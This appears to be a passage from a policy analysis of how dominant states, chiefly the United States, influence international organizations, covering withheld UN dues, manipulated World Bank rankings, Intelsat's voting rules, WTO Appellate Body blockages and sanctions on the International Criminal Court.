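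The United States also had a much more direct interest in the outcome than in 2006. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States soon joined. By September 2026 the United States had been at war with Iran for more than six months. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but the IAEA Board has no such rule, so the United States could sponsor a resolution against Iran while bombing it.

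Iran argues that inspectors can't reach its sites because of the attacks. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied that Iran had been in non-compliance and said the Board had ignored the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The argument partly answers the complaints about access since the bombing. Speaking for the four sponsors, Farrey replied in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the IAEA saw no technical or safety reason for keeping inspectors out. But the attacks can't excuse the earlier breach, which the Board found the day before they began.

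Baghaei also pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. The number was 12 of 35, including the member in arrears. In September 2005 it was 13, but two of those were Russia and China, and the United States won them over within five months.

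## Control through money, appointments and the threat to leave

On the IAEA Board, the United States had to win over other governments one at a time. A large contributor can sometimes avoid that work by withholding money, influencing who runs the secretariat or threatening to leave.

### Unpaid dues

The UN General Assembly sets the regular budget and divides it among the members, who are required by treaty to pay. The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at $3.45 billion, with $767 million due from the United States and about $635 million from China. The United States has only one of 193 votes on the budget, but the UN can't spend money it hasn't received.

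The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025. By May 2026 it owed $2.04 billion, according to Reuters' *Guterres says he expects UN budget contribution from US very soon* (2026). In July the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned, "We don't have cash beyond August." An accounting rule had made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to return unspent funds to its members even if it had never received the money. The Assembly changed the rule on 30 June (Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026)).

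In August the US State Department told Congress that it would pay the UN $725 million. An American official told Reuters that any payments would depend on continued reforms. The money arrived about a week before world leaders met in September, as Sputnik Brasil's *EUA pagam US$ 725 milhões à ONU para reduzir dívida, afirma porta-voz* (2026) reports. In October India put total arrears at $1.46 billion for the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, according to Bhardwaj (2026) in *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion*.

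The UN's 2026 budget is 7 percent smaller than the previous one, and António Guterres has proposed cutting another 1.2 percent in 2027 and abolishing or downgrading some posts (Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026)). Some of these cuts are reforms the United States wanted, but the UN is short of cash and would have had to make cuts anyway.

Late payment is only sometimes a form of pressure. In July 2026 China still owed about $430 million for that year, apparently without asking for anything in return. But in 1999 the US Congress agreed to release $926 million of overdue payments in stages if the UN met certain conditions, including a lower American share of the budget. The next year the General Assembly cut the maximum share from 25 to 22 percent, and the other members agreed to pay more so that the United States would pay what it already owed.

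### Gifts with instructions

Many UN agencies get most of their money from voluntary contributions, which donors can earmark for a particular country or purpose. At the World Health Organization (WHO), compulsory dues covered less than a fifth of the budget in the early 2020s, and donors had tied most of the rest to specific uses. Members still voted on the agency's priorities, but the WHO could fully carry out only those that donors funded.

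In December 2025 the United States pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian work in 17 countries it had selected, leaving out Afghanistan. It told UN agencies to "adapt, shrink or die".

Earmarking is legal and probably brings in money that donors would not give otherwise. Agencies can refuse a gift, though this is hard when they need the money to pay staff. A donor can therefore decide which parts of a mandate an agency carries out, even if it never asks the agency to do anything outside that mandate.

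### Who gets the top jobs

Apart from acting heads, every president of the World Bank has been American and every managing director of the IMF has been European. No treaty requires this. Each institution's executive directors choose its head, and a simple majority of the votes is enough. The United States and the European countries together hold almost half the votes at the IMF, and they usually support each other's candidates.

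The custom survived its first real contest at the World Bank in 2012, when Jim Yong Kim, an American physician, defeated Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister and a former managing director of the Bank. In 2019 the IMF's governors abolished an age limit so that Europe's candidate, Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria, could take the job at 66. The United States can also block a European candidate, as it did in 2000, when it rejected Germany's first candidate for the IMF and Germany proposed someone else.

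The custom excludes most of the world's candidates and makes the rest depend on a few finance ministries, much as candidates for UN Secretary-General depend on the permanent members. However, a head's nationality doesn't determine what he or she does in office.

A powerful member can also try to remove an organization's head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed, and American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, because inspections there would have weakened the case for an invasion.

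In March 2002 the United States asked the organization's 41-member executive council to declare no confidence in Bustani. Only 17 members agreed, far short of the required two-thirds of the whole council. The United States then called a special conference of all member states, where removing him required only two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The United States paid 22 percent of the organization's budget and had reportedly threatened to withhold its dues if he stayed. In April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part voted to remove him.

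In July 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful. The judges reasoned that an organization cannot be independent if its members can dismiss its head at will. Bustani got compensation but not his job, and by then the United States had invaded Iraq. Most of the governments that did not want to dismiss him had abstained, which did not protect him. Mohamed ElBaradei kept his post at the IAEA in 2005 because enough governments were willing to support him.

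### The threat to leave

A threat to leave gives a member leverage if the others can't easily do without it, as Stone's theory of informal control predicts. The United States made such a threat in the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that post offices pay one another to deliver foreign mail. These rates made it cheap to send small parcels from China to the United States, and in October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave. No other member could have taken over deliveries to American addresses. The following September the members agreed to let countries with large volumes of incoming mail set their own rates, and the United States stayed.

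Money is easier to replace. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine even though American law would then stop US payments, which made up 22 percent of the budget. UNESCO lost the money but kept Palestine as a member. The United States left in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. The latest threat to leave was weaker because UNESCO had found other donors during the earlier US absences, and by 2025 the United States provided only about 8 percent of its budget.

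The United States left the WHO in January 2026, taking away roughly 18 percent of the agency's funding. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, to $4.2 billion, and cut a large share of its staff. The other members agreed to pay 20 percent more in dues. The United States was hard to replace, but President Trump had ordered the withdrawal on his first day in office, before any negotiations. Members have little reason to make concessions if they don't believe concessions will persuade the departing country to stay.

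The same month, Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 more organizations, including 31 UN bodies. A country that leaves an organization gives up whatever influence membership provided, but its threats to leave others become more credible. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has given the International Energy Agency a year to drop its "net-zero" agenda or the United States will leave, according to a video in Patteson's *World Bank scraps climate financing after facing pressure from Trump* (2026).

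Small members rarely have this kind of leverage. In 2025 Nicaragua announced it was leaving UNESCO because the agency had given a press freedom prize to a Nicaraguan newspaper. UNESCO said it regretted the decision to leave but did not withdraw the prize.

### The Doing Business rankings

Until 2021 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. Bank staff calculated the rankings without a vote by the member states.

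In June 2020 employees reported that someone had tampered with the data. The Bank's review found problems affecting four countries, and Taipei Times (2020) and Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business* give the corrections:

| Country | Edition | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62nd and the most improved | 63rd and no longer the most improved |
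| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34th | 28th and among the ten most improved |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had made the changes and why. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

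In 2017 the Bank was asking its members for more capital. Its managers feared that one important shareholder would reduce its commitment, and China worried about how the Bank would divide the new shares. From May, Chinese officials complained to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. But staff calculated that China would fall to 85th in the next edition, because similarly ranked countries had improved faster. On 16 October a manager approved the report for printing.

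The next day two of Kim's aides met the report's managers to discuss how to raise China's rank. They asked for a calculation that included Hong Kong's data, which would have raised China to 70th. On 18 October Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over the matter and rejected the Hong Kong option for political reasons. She asked for another calculation that used only the better result from Beijing or Shanghai instead of an average. That would have raised other countries too, so the head of the research department suggested publishing the real numbers with an explanation.

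Instead, a few managers worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was advising Georgieva, to find individual figures they could change. They wanted figures that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to other data. They chose three, on business registration, credit and taxes. For example, they gave China more points for a law on secured loans because experts had disagreed about its effect. The changes raised China's score from 64.5 to 65.3 and put it back in 78th place. Georgieva thanked the head of research for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

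An outsider would have found this very hard to notice, because each change was defensible as a matter of judgement. But the managers had started with the rank they wanted and then looked for judgements that would produce it.

For the 2020 edition Djankov, by then in a senior research post, wanted to remove Jordan from the top of the list of most improved countries. An employee checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the rankings measured, and a better result would make the advice look effective. One of the changes to Saudi Arabia's data concerned a tax that worked similarly in the United Arab Emirates, so the team altered that country's data too. Azerbaijan lost credit for reforms because Djankov did not believe in them. No government seems to have asked for that change,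 so it was not capture.

Employees told the investigators that they complied because the orders on China came from the top and because they feared Djankov. Some were on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States. The team also had few written rules to cite when it objected. Nobody raised concerns about the report with the research department's managers until Djankov had left the Bank.

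Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes, and Kim said that aides might have misunderstood him. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 report, but emails contradicted him. Georgieva, who was running the IMF when the findings came out, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with them (IMF, 2021). The IMF's Executive Board decided that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly (Kurtenbach, 2021). The US Treasury saw no basis for replacing her without further direct evidence (U.S. Treasury, 2021).

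For judging capture, Georgieva's personal role matters less than the Bank's confirmation that the figures were wrong. It is less clear that China caused this in the sense the definition requires. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct, and governments often complained about their rankings. But the Bank needed China's goodwill in the capital negotiations, Chinese officials made their wishes plain, and the managers broke the Bank's standards to satisfy them. This was a mild form of capture and, as in Malis and colleagues' model, it needed no explicit request.

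The Bank ended the report on 16 September 2021, the day it published the investigation, saying that trust in its research was "vital" (World Bank, 2021). A successor, Business Ready, began in 2024 without an overall ranking.

### The Treasury's demands of October 2026

Shareholders usually press the IMF and World Bank in private, but on 14 October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, published his demands. The table, based mainly on *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), shows how far the two institutions had met them. It also includes two earlier demands that Bessent said the Bank had met or started to meet.

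| Institution | Demand | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Drop its targets for climate finance | Met in June |
| World Bank | Stop lending to China | Partly met: lending will end by 2031 |
| World Bank | Lift its ban on financing oil and gas extraction | Not formally met, though Bessent welcomed a West African gas project |
| IMF | Examine exchange rates and "non-market" policies more closely | Some progress, but Bessent wanted more |
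| IMF | Cut back lower-value work, such as lending from a trust for long-term risks | Still a demand |
| Both | Freeze or cut the boards' budgets and salaries | Still a demand |
| IMF | Give up its recreation centre and hotel | Still a demand |

The clearest American success is the World Bank's decision to drop its climate lending goal. In 2023, during the Biden administration, the Bank adopted a goal of devoting 45 percent of its lending to projects with climate benefits. The Trump administration pressed it to abandon the goal (The Straits Times' *World Bank to drop climate lending goal*, 2026). The Bank said it was shifting its attention from inputs to outcomes. It kept the rest of its climate plan, according to World Resources Institute's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026).

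World Bank lending to China was falling anyway, from $2.42 billion in 2017 to $750 million in 2025, according to eNCA's *World Bank to phase out lending to China by 2031* (2026). Trump had demanded a complete stop in his first term. Ma's *China's World Bank journey hits lending limit* (2026) attributes the decision to both China's growing wealth and American pressure, and a country that lends so much abroad seems unlikely to still need the Bank's loans. American pressure may have affected when the lending would end more than whether it would.

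Bessent also warned that the IMF must speak up about trade-distorting policies or "risk being sidelined", according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). The IMF still criticized its largest shareholder that same week, calling on the United States to cut spending. One of Bessent's advisers responded by recalling "how messy" the IMF's past forecasts had been (International Business Times' *The IMF Called on the U.S. to Reduce Spending. Washington Pushed Back*, 2026).

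### Where oversight ends

Governments that pay for an organization are entitled to supervise it. They have to justify the expense to their taxpayers, and secretariats can waste money or take on work nobody asked them to do. A member that pays 22 percent of the UN's budget but has only one vote in 193 has few other ways to insist on savings.

This is a good defence of most of Bessent's list. Members may decide what an organization works on and how much it spends, and the World Bank's board is as entitled to drop a climate target as to adopt one. The defence is weaker for withholding compulsory dues, because a member that does this breaks its own promise, even if the reforms it wants are sensible. Withholding dues is not capture in itself, but Bustani's dismissal does look like it, since the United States had sought it and the tribunal found it unlawful.

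Funders have no comparable right to decide what an organization's experts conclude. Other governments and investors use those conclusions because they expect them to be the same whoever pays. China was entitled to complain about the method behind its ranking, and the Bank could have changed that method openly for every country, but its managers were wrong to choose the rank before the method.

Bessent's request about exchange rates is harder to classify. The IMF is supposed to study them, so asking for more analysis is ordinary oversight. But its economists know which answer the Treasury expects. If they conclude that China's currency is undervalued, they may be right, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether they would have published the opposite finding.

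## Voting rules that limit a dominant member

A voting rule has held against a dominant state only if that state wanted a different outcome, tried to get it and failed. Few rules have been tested this way. Organizations that decide by consensus leave little record of what their strongest member gave up, and a strong member that never objected may have been content with the outcome. A state can also lose an honest policy dispute without having tried to capture the organization. But a rule that can't stop a dominant member from winning an ordinary dispute probably won't stop it from getting something improper.

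Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the most informative case. Its members negotiated the voting rules twice, and American documents show what the United States wanted the second time.

### Intelsat's interim rules

In 1964 the United States was far enough ahead in satellites to build a global system alone. It chose a shared system, Intelsat, largely to win goodwill during the Cold War, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which suggests copying parts of the design for AI. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but lacked the technology. The American member of Intelsat was COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 law.

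Each member's votes on the governing committee equalled its share of the investment. The annex to the treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. Countries that joined later could take at most 17 percent in total, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. New members therefore could not push the American share below about 50.6 percent.

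COMSAT could win any ordinary vote alone, as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended the meeting. But fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 votes in addition to those of COMSAT, the largest member. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so COMSAT also needed at least one European government. If the committee did not agree within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 for some decisions about the first satellites. COMSAT could then go ahead with just those three countries, so a united Europe could delay the system but not stop it.

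COMSAT also managed the satellites. It drafted the budgets, recommended designs and chose most contractors, although the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. The United States therefore had a majority, a veto and control of the staff work. Most of the committee's decisions were unanimous, so there is little sign that the 12.5-vote rule ever stopped COMSAT from doing something it wanted.

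### The promised renegotiation

The 1964 treaty was temporary. It required the committee to submit a report recommending permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of that report. European governments wanted this promise because everyone expected their technology to improve and strengthen their bargaining position. American negotiators could accept it because they cared most about early choices, particularly the type of satellite.

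*INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of U.S. government briefing papers from late 1968, records that the United States had proposed a two-thirds majority for important decisions. This would have preserved its veto as long as it held more than a third of the votes. European governments wanted a rule under which even the two or three largest members together could not block or impose a decision. American officials concluded that a permanent veto was "not obtainable" and discussed what they might get for giving it up, such as a guarantee that COMSAT would remain manager for some years.

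The Intelsat talks took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, recalls in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began, and that the other members wanted it to stop being an American organization. Australia and Japan drafted the compromise that led to a breakthrough in 1970. The United States had insisted on including both countries in the 1964 talks as a counterweight to Europe.

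| | Interim rules, 1964 | American proposal, 1967–68 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on one member's votes | None | 50% | 40% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5, or plus 8.5 for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes | Two-thirds of the votes, or all board members but three |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT, with a possible change later | COMSAT for six years, then Intelsat's own staff |
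| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The permanent treaty, INTELSAT (1971), divided any votes above the 40 percent limit equally among the other members of the board. With 40 percent, the United States could still have blocked a two-thirds majority, but a decision could also pass if no more than three board members withheld their support, however many votes they held. To block a decision, the United States therefore needed three allies on a board of about twenty or more. The 1968 papers had predicted that it could almost always find at least two allies. The United States had lost its veto, but it would usually still be able to stop a decision it strongly opposed.

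The United States wanted a higher limit, a veto and a single global system, and got none of them. But it kept COMSAT as manager for six years, which was similar to the trade its officials had considered.

IMF members also review their quotas regularly, but these reviews affect the American share much less because quota changes need 85 percent of the votes. The draft rules for the Intelsat conference gave each delegation one vote and required a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. American officials had rejected weighted votes because other members would have treated the request as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat.

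Even so, the promise to renegotiate did not force the United States to give anything up. The interim treaty stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so the United States could have rejected every proposal and kept its majority. But that would have angered the countries whose goodwill it had wanted from the start, and COMSAT expected its share to fall anyway as other countries used the satellites more. The clause set a date for a conference, and it worked because the United States still wanted something from the other members then.

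### After the American share was capped

American power over satellites came from Europe's dependence on American rockets as well as from votes. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, Johnson told COMSAT's president in January 1971 that the United States would commit itself in advance to launching separate European satellites only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved them. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States objected that a satellite would seriously harm Intelsat. In 1974 the United States launched Symphonie, a French and German satellite, but only for experimental use. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979.

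By the 1980s the United States wanted competitors to Intelsat. Reagan (1984), in *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems*, declared that separate systems were "required in the national interest". The treaty required the United States to consult Intelsat before allowing them, and the U.S. Code (2011) made approval conditional on that consultation. But Intelsat's findings were only recommendations. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead without penalty even if Intelsat, which then had 110 members, found that the new systems would do it serious economic harm.

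In the 1990s other members slowed US efforts to restructure Intelsat. Gleason, a US official, testified in 1997 that the negotiations "have not moved swiftly or smoothly" and that many members liked things as they were. In 2000 Congress passed a law that called for full privatization (GAO, *Telecommunications*, 2004). *47 USC 763* set a deadline of April 2001 and required regulators to use privatization as a criterion when granting licences, which put Intelsat's access to the American market at risk.

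Intelsat became a private company in 2001, partly because of American pressure and partly because regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had made a shared system less valuable to other rich countries too. Intelsat's rules had at most delayed an outcome the United States wanted, and no cap on American votes could limit the country's other means of pressure.

### Double majorities

Under a double majority rule, a decision must win two separate counts, so a state that is strong in only one cannot decide alone. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, extends the idea to four groups called chambers.

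| Body | What a contested decision needs |
|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund | Two-thirds of a 14-member committee, including a majority of its seven developed and of its seven developing countries |
| Global Environment Facility | 60 percent of participating countries, and countries that gave 60 percent of the money |
| International Seabed Authority's council | Two-thirds of the votes, with no majority against in any of four chambers |
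| EU Council | 55 percent of states, with 65 percent of the EU's population |

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its decisions need a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within both the developed and developing country groups, but the second requirement adds little to the first. If all 14 members vote, ten must be in favour, so any five can block a decision. The group majorities matter only when exactly four members object and all four are from the same group. The United States has one vote on the committee, so to block a decision it needs three other developed countries or any four members to join it.

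In 2007 governments agreed to phase out a group of chemicals called HCFCs faster, and the Fund's members then argued for more than two years over which factories it should pay to convert. Donors wanted to exclude recently built factories, and some proposed cut-off dates went back to 2000. Developing countries wanted a later date. In 2010 the committee settled on September 2007, the month of that agreement. Neither side could impose its choice, but the donors acted as a group, so the dispute was not a clear test of whether the rule limits a single dominant state.

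The United States pressed the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, to adopt a formula that would divide its money among countries partly according to how well they were governed. Many developing countries objected, and under the double-majority rule they had enough votes to block the formula in a formal vote. But the Facility depends on donors to refill its funds every four years, and the United States linked its contributions to the reform. In 2005 the council adopted a version of the formula by consensus, which gave the United States most of what it wanted. This was hard bargaining rather than capture, since rewarding good performance was within the Facility's mandate, but the double majority did not protect developing countries as intended.

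The Seabed Authority's chambers represent large consumers of minerals, investors in seabed mining, mineral exporters and developing countries. The first three have four members each. Governments added the chambers in 1994 to meet American objections to the original treaty and reserved a seat for the United States among the consumers. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement but the Senate never approved membership, which casts doubt on Forethought's claim that the United States is absent because the Authority lacks weighted voting.

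The main dispute at the Authority has been over whether to allow mining before the rules for it are finished. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors a mining company, invoked a clause that gave the council two years to finish them. The council missed that deadline in July 2023 and then its own target of 2025. Nauru is not a dominant state, however, and the United States did not need the support of any of the chambers, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law.

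The best test in the EU came in October 2024, when governments voted in committee on the European Commission's proposal for tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Germany, the largest member, opposed the tariffs because its carmakers sell and build so many cars in China. The committee uses the EU Council's double majority, and the Commission could go ahead unless 15 states with 65 percent of the EU's population voted against the proposal. Only five states, with about 23 percent, did so. Ten voted in favor and twelve abstained, and the tariffs took effect.

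Germany did better in March 2023, when the Commission needed a double majority for a law ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 2035. Germany, Italy, Poland and Bulgaria together have well over 35 percent of the EU's population, so they could block it. Germany held back its support until the Commission promised an exception for cars that run only on synthetic fuel. A large member's influence under this rule therefore depends heavily on whether it needs to block a decision or pass one. But the three largest members cannot block a law by themselves, even with almost half of the EU's population, because a blocking minority must include at least four states.

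### Equal votes at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote, and its council takes most decisions by majority. Forethought notes that this was controversial at the start, when outside observers favoured weighted voting. Members pay according to the size of their economies, so Germany pays far more than Portugal but has the same voting power.

In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's most expensive machine. Germany and Britain held out because they wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay more. Outvoting them would have been pointless, because CERN could not build the collider without their money. The council approved the project that December, after the host countries offered extra contributions. Two years later Germany, under financial strain after reunification,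 demanded a lower payment, and the council reduced contributions for every member.

### The problem of low stakes

These rules may have held only when the strongest member cared little about the outcome or could get what it wanted elsewhere. This is likely given how governments choose voting rules. Forethought finds that the strictest ones usually cover money, security and treaty amendments, so states tend to keep a veto where they have most to lose. Rules that deny the strongest member a veto are therefore most common on issues where it has least reason to block decisions.

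Intelsat mostly fits this explanation. The United States kept its majority while members chose and built the first satellites, then gave it up when the remaining decisions mattered less. The permanent treaty also exempted separate satellites used only for national security, so the American military never depended on Intelsat's votes. But the stakes were not trivial. Washburn recalls that COMSAT's chairman seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

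The Multilateral Fund also fits this pattern. In 1990 the United States at first refused to support new money for the Fund, then changed its mind within weeks. The Fund's first budget was only $160 million over three years, and American chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority and kept its own route to mining.

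At the Global Environment Facility and CERN, large contributors cared about the result and got much of what they wanted despite the voting rules. They did not need to leave, because the organizations could not easily replace their money.

Germany's defeat over the car tariffs is the best evidence against the objection. One of its most important industries was at risk, and it had no good way to avoid the decision. EU members have handed trade policy to the union, so Germany can't set its own tariffs, and leaving the EU would hurt it far more than a trade dispute with China. However, Germany is much less dominant in the EU than the United States was in satellites in 1964. It has less than a fifth of the EU's population and about a quarter of its economic output.

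None of these cases shows a voting rule stopping a state with that much dominance when it cared greatly about the issue and had a good outside option. This doesn't prove that no rule could, because governments rarely put such matters to a vote. But the EU case suggests that a rule is more likely to hold if members have given up the means to act alone.

### Deadlock

Rules that stop one state from imposing a decision also make it easier for others to block one. On the Seabed Authority's council, three members of a four-member chamber can block a decision that the other 33 members support. Governments struggled to agree on mining rules mainly because they disagreed about the environment and royalties, but the chambers also gave several small groups the power to hold out.

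The chambers make it hard to adopt general rules but also hard to reject a particular mine, so deadlock can allow mining to go ahead. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two members of a four-member chamber could therefore save a plan that the other 34 countries opposed.

If a decision about the first satellites was stalled for 60 days, Intelsat's interim treaty lowered the vote threshold for approving it. This limited deadlock, but it also meant that European governments could delay an American plan for only 60 days.

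## Independent courts, prosecutors and inspectors

Organizations sometimes give a decision to judges, prosecutors or inspectors instead of governments. These officials usually serve fixed terms, apply a legal or technical standard, and may not take instructions from any government, including their own. States don't vote on the officials' findings, so no state can outvote them. A dominant state can still try to influence who gets these jobs, withhold what they need for their work, or refuse to act on the result.

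### What protects a judge

A judge who cannot serve a second term has less reason to please the governments that make appointments. Published reasons help too, because outside lawyers can check whether a ruling follows from the law. But if judges sign their individual votes, a government that dislikes a ruling knows whom to punish. Three international courts handle these problems differently:

| | WTO Appellate Body | International Criminal Court | EU Court of Justice |
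|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | All WTO members, by consensus | Two-thirds of the member states voting | All EU governments, by agreement |
| Term | Four years, renewable once | Nine years, not renewable | Six years, renewable |
| If governments can't agree on a successor | The seat stays empty | They keep voting until someone wins | The sitting judge stays on |
| Individual votes | Anonymous | Published under the judge's name | Secret |

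All three depend on governments for money, and none has a police force to carry out its rulings.

### The WTO Appellate Body

The WTO settles trade disputes in two stages. A panel hears the case first, and the losing side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, where three of the seven members heard each appeal. The governments that designed this system in the 1990s made rulings almost impossible to block, because a ruling took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. But appointments to the Appellate Body needed consensus, so any one WTO member could prevent them.

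From 2004, the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the United States over "zeroing", a method of calculating how much foreign firms were dumping, or selling exports for less than they charge at home. Suppose a foreign firm sells one machine in the United States for $10 less than its home price and another for $10 more. On average there is no dumping. American officials counted the second sale as zero instead of letting it offset the first, which produced average dumping of $5 per machine and justified a tariff. The United States changed much of its method but maintained that it had never agreed to a ban.

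In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, citing rulings he had helped write. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment from 2017. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

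The United States still blocks appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members and for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the seats, and the United States refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Panels continue to hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the ruling never takes effect. The United States did this in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs, and other governments, including Indonesia, have done it too.

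At the November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. The United States blocked the request, which WTO rules allow only the first time a government asks. Brazil will probably get its panel on its second request, but if it wins, the United States can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants agree in advance to send their appeals against one another to arbitrators. Japan and Britain joined later, and in December 2022 the arbitrators decided their first case, over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The arrangement has preserved appeals among governments that want them, but it does not help Brazil in its dispute with the United States, which has not joined.

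### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not among its 125 member states. Its founding treaty, the 1998 Rome Statute, allows it to prosecute members' nationals for these crimes wherever they occur, and people of any nationality for crimes on a member's territory. It could therefore prosecute American soldiers for such crimes in Afghanistan, a member state.

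In 2017 Fatou Bensouda, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, asked its judges for permission to investigate crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged torture by American forces and the CIA. The United States opposed the investigation and revoked her visa in April 2019. A week later the judges refused permission, partly because they expected little cooperation from the governments involved. Appeal judges reversed that decision in March 2020, and the United States put financial sanctions on Bensouda that September. The Biden administration lifted the sanctions in 2021. A few months later her successor, Karim Khan, announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give the American cases lower priority.

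Khan cited limited resources and the scale of the other crimes, which were reasonable grounds. But the United States got most of what it wanted, and outsiders can't tell how much the earlier threats affected his choice. If they did affect it, this is the best example of a great power changing what the ICC did.

Khan was less accommodating later. The judges issued a warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in 2023, and in 2024 for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a former defence minister over the war in Gaza. Russia and the United States both retaliated against Court officials personally. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine of them in their absence to between three and a half and fifteen years in prison. The United States has sanctioned thirteen judges and prosecutors since February 2025. The Court's president, Tomoko Akane, who is under sanctions herself,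 told the UN General Assembly by video in November that they include half of the Court's eighteen judges. Akane (2026), in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, explained that she could not attend because of "extraordinary circumstances".

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) as an institution. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) describes a video in which the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, warned that the United States would put an end to the Court if it did not drop what he called its threats. The United States pays the Court no dues it could withhold. Its leverage comes from its ability to cut banks and technology companies off from the American market if they serve the Court. *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a temporary licence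 covers the Court's basic operations for 180 days, which the State Department described as time for members to make progress on American concerns.

That period ends on 7 April 2027. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the United States wants the Court's powers to apply only to members' nationals. Members opened their annual meeting on 30 November without a plan to amend the treaty, though several diplomats said privately that members could clarify whether the Court may prosecute sitting leaders of non-member states. Members had moved the meeting from New York to The Hague and cut it from eleven days to eight because of the sanctions and American visa restrictions, according to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026). A formal change to the Court's jurisdiction would need ratification by seven-eighths of the members, or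 110 states, and would take effect a year after that, too late for the April deadline.

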